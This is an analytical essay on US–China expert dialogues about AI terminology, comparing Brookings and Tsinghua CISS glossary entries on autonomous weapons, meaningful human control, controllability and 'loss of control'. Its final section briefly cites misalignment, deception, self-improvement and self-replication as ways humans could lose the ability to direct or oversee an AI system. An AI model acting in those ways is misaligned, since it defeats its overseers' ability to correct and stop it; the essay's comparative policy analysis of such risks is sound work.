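# Shared AI safety terminology in US–China expert dialogues

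## The dialogues and why their participants wanted definitions

American and Chinese experts have met in unofficial talks about artificial intelligence (AI) since the late 2010s, and they have spent a good part of that time trying to learn what the other side means by terms such as "loss of control" (失控, shīkòng; roughly, a state in which people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system), "meaningful human control" (a standard for how much people must know about, and decide on, a weapon's use of force) and "red line" (a behaviour or capability that no AI system should show). Such talks have produced two sets of documents. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have published parallel glossaries, in which each side wrote its own definitions of largely the same terms, with no agreed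 common text. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of scientists, have produced joint statements, which participants sign in a single wording.

None of these texts binds a government. But in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents, and anyone drafting or reading a message on it will need terms like these. How much of the terminology do the texts settle, and where do they only record a difference between the two sides? Would any of it help officials who, in an emergency, might have only a few hours to work out what the other side is telling them?

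### Talks outside government

Diplomats use "Track I" for talks between governments and "Track II" for unofficial talks between experts, former officials and retired officers of different countries. The attraction of Track II is candour, as Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, argued in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). That article covers a series of talks separate from the Brookings–CISS one. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–CISS talks, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that experts can also explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability" about the result.

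Many of the participants know their governments well. The American team met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting to discuss its plans, and arranged to meet them again afterwards. A former senior official on the team told DefenseScoop that the usual method was to talk to old colleagues and debrief them "over a beer". The former official also assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans, and did not mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence would reach Beijing faster. Some meetings, called Track 1.5, include serving officials. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) covered one held in Beijing in August 2026, where Chinese government agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, with AI on the agenda.

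A Track II definition is only weak evidence of what a government might accept, because officials are not bound by it even if they have heard about it or commented on a draft.

### The Brookings–CISS dialogue

The longest-running source of shared AI vocabulary is the dialogue between Brookings and CISS. In *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a Brookings webinar transcript, CISS deputy director Xiao Qian recalled that a forum in July 2019 included a session on AI governance. Afterwards Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, about a bilateral dialogue on AI and national security. Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, remembered that the idea came from worry about widespread talk of an AI arms race, very low trust, and the near absence of contact between the two countries on the subject. His group also thought that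 norms against nuclear proliferation had started between two superpowers and then spread to other countries, so two countries seemed a better place to begin than the whole world.

The teams kept their discussions confidential for over a year. Then *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) described the first three rounds, held in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online in October 2020. John Allen, who led the American side, was president of Brookings and a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan. Colin Kahl, a former Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, later took over. The later in-person rounds met in third countries (Germany, Indonesia, Italy and the United Arab Emirates), and people on both sides tend to describe the whole dialogue that way, although the first round was in Beijing. The teams had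 held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

Two private funders have paid for the work, as Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* acknowledged in April 2024. They are the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, the Australian philanthropy of the mining magnate Andrew Forrest.

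The early rounds dealt with AI-enabled weapons. The teams discussed whether some targets should be off limits to these weapons, how to keep human oversight over them, whether to restrict the data that trains them, and what part the two countries should play in making international norms. According to Fu and Allen, both teams affirmed that such weapons should comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". But oversight and control are different things, and "appropriate" can mean almost anything, so two delegations could agree to that sentence with quite different weapons in mind. The Chinese side had already suggested one remedy, a scale of five levels from semi-automated to fully automated weapons, so that people could say how much human involvement went with each.

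Since then the agenda has moved towards advanced AI in general. CISS (2024) reported that more than 30 participants discussed the concept of catastrophic risk in Venice in October 2024. A year later in Dubai, according to CISS's report on the thirteenth round (2025), participants ran exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, and worked on the language of "loss of control". The fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, drew over 40 people, and CISS (2026) put clarifying "loss of control", the hardest term on the list, first among its topics.

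The dialogues have used exercises of this kind for years. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the American scenarios, told the Brookings webinar that she deliberately left out which country had suffered the accident so that either side could discuss it without defending itself. When the delegations met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. Each delegation also learned about the other's fears from the scenarios the other chose to write.

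### The scientists' dialogues

IDAIS has a different and wider membership. Its first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, with scientists from China, the United States, Britain, the rest of Europe and Canada. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, convened it with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The meeting produced a joint statement in English and Chinese, with 19 signatories, which already called for red lines. Russell's research centre, CHAI, published it in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Further meetings followed in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and, in 2026, London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. The non-profit Safe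 AI Forum organises the meetings. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens the series to the Pugwash conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists that contributed to several arms control treaties.

Readers can see disputes over terms in a parallel glossary but not in a joint statement, whose signatories have to compromise on a disputed word or choose a vaguer one. However, a joint statement gives everyone the same sentence to cite.

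### What went wrong without definitions

Kahl told the 2025 webinar that participants in the Brookings–CISS talks noticed early on that they lacked shared definitions of key AI terms, and that this was a "limiting factor" in understanding each other precisely. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology working group in September 2023, said everyone agreed that the two countries had to manage the risks of AI, but nobody could say exactly which risks. Some of the risks they discussed were old cybersecurity worries that AI had made larger, and the group had trouble isolating what was new. Xiao Qian said the glossary was one of the dialogue's three main aims, alongside identifying risks and finding some consensus on military rules, and that a glossary of nuclear terms by the five recognised nuclear powers had encouraged the teams.

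For a specific misunderstanding one has to go to the talks that Shanahan joined around 2020. Participants there were drafting definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and it took the Americans a while to see that their Chinese counterparts had a different idea of what a lethal autonomous weapons system was. "We were talking past each other," Shanahan told DefenseScoop. The difference became clear only when both sides put their definitions in writing. Ordinary words gave trouble too: an American would say "system", and the Chinese equivalent might come back from translation as "platform". Nor did a common word guarantee a common standard. Another American participant remembered a discussion of acceptable error rates in which a Chinese official proposed a "75% safety level", and the Americans asked in disbelief whether a one-in-four chance of an accident was all right.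 (The official may have been joking.)

Meserole gave a more strategic reason for writing things down. Each team circulated memos before the early rounds, and Meserole found the ones on how AI systems fail most useful. If each country believes that the other does not understand those failures and will not guard against them, each has a reason to cut corners and deploy first. A memo from the other side that describes the same failures weakens that reason, though it may not reach the people who buy weapons.

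Shared definitions cannot settle every disagreement. At the same webinar, the moderator, Ryan Hass, observed that the Chinese participants had been more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities, and about how soon it might arrive. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member of the dialogue, doubted that the technology available at the time would lead to AGI at all, while Xiao Qian said that experts inside China argued fiercely about it. The two teams could have adopted one definition of AGI and still disagreed about the forecast. In such cases, a definition can help people see that their disagreement is not just about the meaning of a word, which is useful but modest. Dong Ting claimed no more than this, saying, in the version printed in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025), that the aim was "understanding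 why we define things differently".

Participants' own remarks suggest that the teams also worked on vocabulary because it was something they could still discuss. Dong said that terminology gave the two sides "conceptual meeting points" in a period when substantive dialogue had become increasingly difficult, and Xiao said that new sanctions made the meetings harder. None of these speakers described a round that broke down over the meaning of a word, and I would not infer from the years they spent on a glossary that missing definitions were the main obstacle between them.

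One exercise in the Thailand series suggests that distrust can be an obstacle even when both sides understand the word "accident". Participants imagined two countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land". Because of a faulty algorithm, one country's weapon hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The participants soon concluded that nobody would believe this explanation in a relationship as tense as the one between the US and China.

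### The official talks

Governments came to the subject later than the experts did, and have met on it less often.

- November 2023: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorse an official dialogue on AI.
- May 2024: envoys of the two governments hold the first such meeting, in Geneva.
- November 2024: in Lima, Biden and Xi affirm that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
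- 2025: after President Donald Trump and Xi meet in Busan, both sides say they will continue to pursue cooperation on AI.
- May 2026: at a summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agree to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
- September 2026: around Xi's state visit to the United States, the two governments announce the dialogue's next exchange and the incident channel.

Hass, a former official who now directs the China centre at Brookings, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast because the two delegations arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they might achieve. Ordinary diplomatic preparation would have prevented that, even without a glossary. No formal discussion of AI risks followed for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina. The fresh start in May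 2026 still left the subject of the talks open. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, while the Chinese announcement gave no details of scope.

The unofficial talks may have shaped the official ones. A participant in the Thailand series thought that AI would probably not have been on the leaders' list in November 2023 without Track II, because officials needed time to get comfortable with so complicated a subject. That is plausible, though the participant had put years into Track II. Forrest went further at the 2025 webinar and credited the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons to the publication of a "common glossary". The dates do not fit that claim well. According to Brookings' account of the dialogue, the two teams of experts had reported their common position on nuclear weapons, their best-known agreement, in April 2024, before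 they had published any definitions. The glossaries came out that August.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese versions of the September 2026 agreement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's official name for AI in general. A day later, China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

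## How the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary works

In the Brookings–CISS glossary, neither side had to accept what the other wrote. Readers have to compare two texts, as they do with the two governments' announcements of the incident channel.

Agreeing on a definition takes more work. The European Union and the United States keep a single list of AI terms, the EU-US Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. For its second edition, experts from both sides added 13 terms and amended 24. Each term has one definition that both parties accept, though it may be vague. A translation dictionary, by contrast, pairs a word in one language with the usual word in another, on the assumption that both name the same idea. For "autonomous weapon system" it would give only 自主武器系统.

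A parallel glossary is useful when both sides use the same word for different ideas. An American reader can learn from it that a Chinese diplomat who wants to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons has a very small class of weapons in mind. But readers cannot use it to determine which meaning applies in a document that both governments sign.

### From one planned list to two

The experts first had a joint text in mind. They created a terminology working group at the seventh round of their dialogue, and according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the First Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023) it met for the first time, by video, in August 2023. A month later the two sides' drafts overlapped in 25 entries, and the group intended to release a "joint glossary", according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). By early 2024 Chinese experts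 had proposed 64 terms and American experts 42, and Tsinghua CISS's interim report on the dialogue (2024) credited the two sides with a "joint interpretation" of 25. (The report dates this count to February 2023, six months before the group first met, so it probably means 2024.)

That April, Brookings described a different method. The teams had compared definitions published by their own governments' agencies rather than seeking "the lowest common denominator of a shared definition". They started in Munich in February 2024 with six terms, most of them about weapons and their autonomy. Neither institution's account gives a reason for the change, but time may have been one. The nuclear glossary that had encouraged the teams took ten years of difficult discussions, as Xiao Qian told the Brookings webinar, whereas the AI group published its first lists about a year after its first meeting.

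Those lists came out on 30 August 2024. Brookings (2024) published the American one. Tsinghua CISS published the Chinese one in English as *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and in Chinese as *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024). The Chinese list numbers its entries and the American one doesn't, but the teams did agree on practically the same 26 headings in the same order, from weapons and unmanned platforms, through AI technologies and military command, to the relationship between people and machines.

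The second stage dealt with risk. At the Munich round in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 more terms and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added the nine American definitions in March 2025. They cover catastrophic risk, existential risk, AI controllability, AI governability, intentional escalation, unintentional escalation, "out of control AI-powered military crisis", strategic stability and dual-use technology. In January 2026 Brookings added "loss of control". Its Chinese counterpart is Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a seven-page report on that term by Li Qiang, a scholar of military law. The pace had slowed considerably by then, and about half of the 20 risk terms still had no published definition.

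### Who wrote the entries, and from what

No government endorses either list. Brookings states that "in no case are definitions offered as official or authoritative", and that official policy will supersede them. The Chinese authors call their entries interim findings.

The Chinese list names its 14 authors. Two work at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and two others are retired senior colonels who used to work at the National Defense University. The American list credits "the U.S. experts involved" in the dialogue without naming them. Outsiders can therefore judge how close the Chinese authors are to their armed forces, but have to guess about the Americans from what is publicly known of the delegation.

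The American authors took many of their definitions from the Defense Department's dictionary of military terms, its doctrine for joint operations, its 2022 strategy for responsible AI and its policy on autonomy in weapons (Directive 3000.09). They filled gaps with papers from think tanks and a technical framework for unmanned systems from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Chinese authors used the PLA's glossary of military terms (军语, 2011), a military encyclopaedia, the national standard for AI terminology (GB/T 41867-2022) and a working paper on lethal autonomous weapons that China submitted to United Nations talks in 2022.

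These documents serve different purposes. Directive 3000.09 sets rules for what Pentagon staff may build and how, a working paper for the UN sets out a negotiating position, and a national standard defines terms for industry. Where the glossary pairs the directive with the working paper, readers are comparing an internal rule with a diplomatic proposal, and they learn little about how Chinese officers classify their existing weapons.

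A civilian standard can also miss a term's military meaning. The American list describes a swarm as robots or uncrewed vehicles that coordinate their actions to carry out a task. The Chinese entry opens with the national standard's definition of an "AI cluster", which is data-centre hardware (a group of processors or servers under unified control). The Chinese word 集群 covers both clusters and swarms, which may explain why the definition appears there. A passage from a textbook on swarm intelligence comes closer, explaining how large numbers of simple individuals can do something complex together, but the entry does not explain what the PLA means by a drone swarm.

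Other entries are nearly the same. Both sides describe an unmanned system as an electro-mechanical system, with no human operator aboard, that can exert its power to perform missions. The American text, which comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, excludes missiles, rockets and artillery. The Chinese text has no such exclusion. A footnote points out that the American exclusion is at odds with the Pentagon's dictionary, quoted in another entry on the same list, which calls a guided missile "an unmanned vehicle".

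The glossary's sources can also become outdated. The Chinese entry on loss of control relies on version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, but version 3.0 was out by September 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Brookings calls its glossary a "living document", which is accurate as long as someone keeps revising it.

### Terms with only a near equivalent

Because both teams wrote under the same headings, each sometimes had to define an idea that its own armed forces do not use. Tsinghua CISS explains, for example, that the Chinese term most similar to "chain of command" is "command relationship" (指挥关系). The Pentagon's dictionary defines the chain of command as a succession of commanding officers, from superior to subordinate. The Chinese entry describes a line of authority from the top of the command structure down to the basic combat unit, and adds that commanders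 may "transform" the relationship when operations require it or when units are reorganised.

The two are equivalent for most purposes, but the difference could matter when someone asks who had authority over a unit at a particular moment. An American might expect a fixed list of officers, while a Chinese counterpart might first need to know whether the relationship had changed that day.

The American and Chinese entries for "decision point" match less well. In the Pentagon's usage, it is a point in space and time at which a commander or staff expects to make a key decision, and planners can mark it on a map in advance. The Chinese entry is 定下决心, roughly "to settle one's resolve", which a commander does after receiving an order, grasping the superior's intentions and judging the situation. The Chinese term therefore refers to the act of deciding rather than the occasion for it. If an American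 officer said that a force had "reached its decision point", a listener who relied on the Chinese entry could conclude that the commander had already decided.

The American list also lacks a definition of one Chinese term, "intelligent weapons" (智能武器). The Chinese list defines it in full, drawing on two decades of Chinese scholarship. The definition covers weapons with some ability to make decisions and to recognise, track and attack targets, and adds that people should keep the capability to intervene when such weapons are highly autonomous. Under the same heading, the American list gives only a definition of "intelligence in unmanned systems" from a 2008 technical framework, without saying that this is a substitute. A bilingual dictionary would have hidden all three mismatches.

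### Autonomous weapons

The entries for autonomous weapons best show what the method can do, because the two sides differ on an issue that diplomats have been negotiating for years.

The American entry quotes Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The entry expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The definition does not depend on whether the weapon learns or how well it distinguishes soldiers from civilians. The directive permits autonomous weapons if their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

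The Chinese list contains no general definition of this kind. Its entry quotes the UN working paper, which explains what autonomy is for (chiefly, making weapons less dependent on people and outside resources) and argues that general bans could damage countries' legitimate defence. The paper then proposes two classes. States should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have at least five characteristics:

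- lethality: the weapon has a payload and means sufficient to kill;
- full autonomy: nobody intervenes in or controls the weapon at any stage of its mission;
- impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon after activating it;
- indiscriminate killing: the weapon carries out its lethal task regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets;
- evolution: the weapon learns from its environment and extends its own functions beyond what people predicted.

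Under this wording, such weapons should meet, "but not be limited to", these five conditions. A weapon that meets only four is therefore outside the class, and further conditions could be added. States should regulate "acceptable" weapons, which may be highly autonomous but must remain under human control and comply with international humanitarian law.

Tsinghua CISS's English version loses some of this. It calls the third characteristic "irreversibility", but the Chinese term, 无法终止性, means only that there is no way to stop the weapon. The English also says that acceptable weapons must allow "human intervention at any time", while the Chinese text more exactly requires that people be able to halt the weapon's operation (中止其运行) at any time.

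The table shows how both lists apply to a loitering munition and three variants of it. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. In the base example, the munition hunts enemy radars, its software does not change in the field, and the operator has an abort button.

| Variant | Autonomous under the American entry? | "Unacceptable" under the Chinese entry? | "Acceptable" under the Chinese entry? |
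|---|---|---|---|
| The operator must approve each target | No | No | Yes, if it counts as autonomous at all |
| It attacks radars by itself; the abort button works throughout | Yes | No | Yes, if its use complies with humanitarian law |
| The same weapon, after jamming has cut the link to the operator | Yes | No: it attacks only radars and does not learn | Doubtful: nobody can halt it |
| It has no abort button, attacks anything it meets and changes its own behaviour unpredictably | Yes | Yes | No |

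The abort button makes no difference under the American entry, which counts a weapon as autonomous even if a human supervises it. Under the Chinese entry, the button alone keeps the weapon out of the prohibited class. Removing the button would not put the weapon in that class, because a munition that attacks only radars and runs fixed software still lacks two of the five required characteristics. The jammed munition has no obvious place in the Chinese scheme, because it is too selective and predictable for the class that states should ban but does not meet the condition for the class they should regulate.

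If a Chinese diplomat proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, an American using the Pentagon's definition might think it covered the second row, when it would cover only the fourth. It is hard to imagine an army wanting the weapon in the fourth row, which could as easily attack its owners, so China, or anyone else, would give up very little by banning that class.

There are substantive reasons for the narrow definition, even if it is partly evasive. According to the working paper, a weapon can act autonomously at some stages between observing and attacking without causing indiscriminate harm, which is plainly true of many defensive systems. A government that wants to prohibit whatever its definition covers therefore needs a narrow one. The Pentagon can use a broad definition because it uses the term to decide which weapons need safeguards. A single compromise wording would probably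 have hidden this difference in purpose.

### Meaningful human control

Neither government uses "meaningful human control" as its own term. The Chinese authors begin their entry by warning that the phrase is not an official military term and that scholars developed it in papers. The American authors give no such warning, but they took their text from a 2015 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The Pentagon's preferred phrase, "human judgment", has a separate entry.

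The American entry has three components. First, operators make "informed, conscious decisions" about using weapons. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, designers and testers have made the weapon controllable in practice, and its operators have had proper training. Under the Chinese entry, a person confirms the machine's work at critical points in the mission, such as verifying the target, locking on to it and launching the strike, so that the force does not rely entirely on sensors or on the weapon's own judgement. The Chinese text uses the phrase "final confirmation" (最后确认) for this step, but the English version omits "final".

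The American and Chinese entries on meaningful human control also give different results for this munition. Suppose a trained operator launches a well-tested one, knowing that only enemy radars are transmitting in the area, and watches without intervening as it picks a radar and dives. This very likely satisfies the American entry, since the operator made an informed decision at launch. It seems to fail the Chinese entry, because nobody confirmed the target before the strike, and not pressing an abort button is not the same as confirming. A weapon that China's working paper would class as acceptable can therefore lack meaningful human control under the Chinese entry.

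An officer who approves 40 targets in ten minutes, with 15 seconds for each and only the software's label to judge by, meets the Chinese requirement for confirmation. Under the American wording, the officer does not have meaningful control, because the label isn't enough to judge whether each strike is lawful. Neither definition is stricter overall. The Chinese text requires a human act at particular moments, regardless of how much the human knows, while the American text requires knowledge but may be satisfied by one informed decision at the start.

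Another Chinese entry, "chain of decision", is less clear about the human role. An AI system identifies the target and then carries out "target confirmation", which includes checking that the target is a legitimate object of attack under the laws of war. The AI system's decision is reviewed in a later step, but the entry does not say that a person reviews it. The Chinese experts may have assumed that a human would confirm whatever the machine had checked, as their entry on human control suggests. But "chain of decision" still gives software, at least initially, the legal judgement that the American entry leaves to operators.

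The Chinese list translates "meaningful human control" as 有目的的人类控制, literally "purposeful human control", although 有意义的 would be closer to "meaningful". The difference matters because purposeful control can still be inadequate. Chinese officials also use phrases that the glossary entry leaves out. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, insisted that people must take the leading role (由人主导) in military uses of AI, which the English text in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* gives as "human primacy". The entry contains neither wording, so it would not help an American official understand what the ministry was asking for.

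Dong Ting, the CISS fellow in the working group, chose this term to explain the method at the Brookings webinar. She said the group had used it to map how "different technological traditions, security cultures and risk perceptions" shape each side's understanding of AI. The published entries give the two definitions but little of the reasoning behind them, so readers who were not in the discussions have to work out why one side looks at the operator's knowledge and the other at the sequence of a mission.

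### Controllability and governability

The two sides use "controllability" for overlapping but different properties. The American entry, from March 2025, defines it as "the ability to understand, regulate, and manage an AI system's decisionmaking process and output". The ability to shut a system down falls under a separate term, "governability", which the Pentagon adopted in 2020 as one of its five ethical principles for AI. A governable system is designed to do what its makers intend and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

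The Chinese entry of August 2024 puts the off switch inside controllability (可控性), which it also calls "human control". Human judgement must enter into the research, development, deployment and use of AI, so that people can direct, supervise, evaluate, suspend or terminate what a system does. The entry also calls for accountability mechanisms that leave humans with final responsibility, a matter on which the two American entries are silent. Understanding how a system reaches its decisions comes under two other Chinese headings, transparency and explainability. (Transparency has a limit that the American entry on the same subject lacks: it must not harm national interests.)

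The American and Chinese definitions diverge when people can shut down a system they do not understand. One example would be a large model that plans supply routes for an army. Its operators cannot explain why it ranks one route above another, but they can check every plan before they use it and shut the model down in a second. Under the American definitions, there is a good case for calling the model governable but a poor one for calling it controllable. Under the Chinese definition, it is controllable on most counts, because people can supervise, evaluate and stop it.

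So a Chinese expert who calls this model 可控 may mean that staff can stop it, but an American who relies on the Brookings entry will take this to mean that staff understand it. The reverse mistake could be more alarming. If an American engineer says the model is "not fully controllable", meaning only that it is opaque, a Chinese listener may think nobody can shut it down. The two sides later wrote entries for loss of control, which have to build on these definitions.

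The English edition of the Chinese list also omits a footnote on the entry's sources. In the Chinese edition, the footnote cites two position papers by China's Foreign Ministry, one on military uses of AI and one on AI ethics, along with a guide to ethical standards. The definition is still unofficial, but it draws on more government language than the English edition suggests.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

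Much of the vocabulary in these talks depends on the Chinese word 安全 (ānquán), which means both "safety" and "security". English speakers who work on AI usually use "safety" for accidents or a system's own behaviour, and "security" for attackers or threats to the state. Chinese speakers can make the same distinction by adding words to 安全.

The Chinese version of the UN working paper, for example, calls for autonomous weapons to be 安全、可靠、可控, and the English version has "secure, reliable, manageable". The same three words appear in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the Chinese entry on loss of control quotes, but there the English is "safe, reliable, and controllable". An English reader would think these were two different demands, one to protect weapons from interference and the other to prevent accidents. The reader would also not notice that "manageable" and "controllable"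 both translate 可控, which the glossary lists under "controllability".

The glossary also contains a misleading translation. Under its Chinese entry on trustworthy AI, developers should ensure 社会安全, the safety or security of society. The English edition translates this as "social security", which most English speakers will take to mean pensions and welfare payments.

China's official titles tend to use "safety" in English even where security is a large part of the subject. TC260, which wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, is a national committee for cybersecurity standards, and the word translated as "safety" in the title, 安全, is also the "security" in "cybersecurity" (网络安全). The word can also have a political meaning. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in March 2025 in the name of AI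 safety, and concluded that they encode practices in line with the Communist Party's control of information. If that reading is right, a Chinese official who reports a failure of AI 安全 could mean a dangerous malfunction, a break-in by hackers or a chatbot that produced forbidden political content.

Some translators use both "safety" and "security" instead of choosing one. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* does this in the title of a Chinese institute's report, and AI Safety in China writes "safe/secure" when it translates an essay on national security. This is clumsy, but it stops readers from assuming that the Chinese author meant only one.

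The American list has no entry for "safety" or "security", and the Chinese list of August 2024 has none for 安全, although both lists use these words to define other terms. The glossary could have explained in a few lines how the words correspond. For example, the American list reproduces the Pentagon's definition of "reliable" AI, which requires a system's "safety, security, and effectiveness" to be tested. Because 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", a Chinese translator has to find another word for one of them or print 安全 twice.

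## What "loss of control" means to each side

The American and Chinese entries on loss of control both came out on 20 January 2026, and at first they look alike. The American entry, from Brookings, defines the term as "a context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The possible causes it lists are misalignment, which means that a system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended, and a system's capability for deception, self-improvement and self-replication.

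Li Qiang, who wrote the Chinese entry for Tsinghua CISS and dated it 28 December 2025, gives two conditions. An AI system is out of control if:

- it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" (不能按照人类预期的目标运行); or
- people "are unable to exercise effective oversight and intervention over its operation" (不能对人工智能系统的运行实施有效监督和干预).

The Chinese entry joins its two conditions with "or" (或者), so either one is enough to count as loss of control. The American entry has a similar condition about oversight but none about objectives, and this difference causes most of the disagreement between the two texts.

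### What the "or" does

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to order medicines. After an update, the system starts ordering ten times the needed amount of one drug, and within an hour a pharmacist notices and switches it off. This is a loss of control under the Chinese definition, because the system wasn't doing what people intended, but a malfunction under the American one, because the staff could see what the system was doing and stop it.

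The American authors treat misalignment as something that can cause a loss of control. For Li, a system that departs from its intended objectives is already out of control, even if someone can still shut it down. An American who hears that a Chinese laboratory had a case of 失控 may therefore picture a system that nobody can stop, when the laboratory means one that misbehaved and is now off. Conversely, if an American company admits that its model ignored instructions for a day but insists that there was no loss of control, a Chinese expert may suspect the company of hiding something.

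Read literally, the condition about objectives covers almost any bug, even one that makes a navigation app send a driver the wrong way. Li probably meant something more serious, and describes "abnormal operations or behaviors" as the typical sign, but sets no minimum for harm, duration or the system's power. The American definition has no minimum either, but it needs one less because people seldom lose the ability to direct and oversee a system altogether.

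The choice between "or" and "and" matters too. A person who is "unable to read or write" can do neither, and if "unable to direct or oversee" works the same way, the American entry applies only when people have lost both abilities. Li joins oversight and intervention with "and", so that losing one of them is enough, and requires them to be "effective". A drone that has stopped obeying its operators but still sends them pictures is out of control under the Chinese entry, but not under a strict reading of the American one, because the operators can still oversee it. Few Americans would accept that result. The American entry was probably meant to cover the loss of either ability, and a few more words could make that clear.

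Li derived the condition about objectives from the word "control". A standard dictionary defines it as being in charge of something and keeping it within bounds, and a textbook on command and control adds that a controller must be able to assess a thing accurately and correct its course. Loss of control is then anything short of that. It can mean that the thing no longer follows the rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer manage it, and Li's definition has a condition for each. Ordinary Chinese usage may have helped Li reach this definition. A car, a crowd or a temper can 失控, so the word describes what the thing does, whereas the English noun suggests somebody who had control and lost it.

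Starting with the meaning of control is a careful approach because, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), work on loss of control often does not explain what control is or exactly what people lose when they lose it.

The broad sense isn't unique to Chinese, either. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects meanings of the term from other industries. American road-safety regulators use it for a car that swings away from the driver's intended path, and aviation authorities use it for an aircraft that leaves its intended flight path. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from safety engineering in which designers set the limits within which a system is safe. The system's controllers have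 lost control of it when it operates outside those limits, which is close to Li's first condition.

The nearest American match is in a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Its definition, which Stix and colleagues reproduce, covers an AI system that acts contrary to its instructions, exceeds its intended scope or pursues goals its designers did not intend. Any one of these, or of several other items listed, is enough to meet the definition. A Chinese official who had read the bill but not the glossary could reasonably conclude that both countries use the broad sense.

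### Where Li's definition comes from

Li had to construct a definition of AI loss of control because, as the entry's opening sentence states, Chinese literature had no established one. The Chinese wording, 尚不存在 ("does not yet exist"), is blunter. Stix and colleagues found no consensus in the English-language literature either, and half a year later Gruetzemacher (2026) wrote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that there was still no generally agreed definition.

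Li's main official source was the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the standards committee TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released in September 2025 with guidance from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, notes that the framework is not binding. But its contributors included companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, as well as influential research institutes close to the government, and Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into binding standards much faster than the United States would turn similar guidance into rules.

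The new principles in this version include preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the move towards keeping the technology under human control a "major leap" (China Daily, 2025). An appendix on trustworthy AI addresses loss of control first and calls for a system of human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations", the framework recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control". But it covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer note that China's binding AI rules have so far focused mainly on political content.

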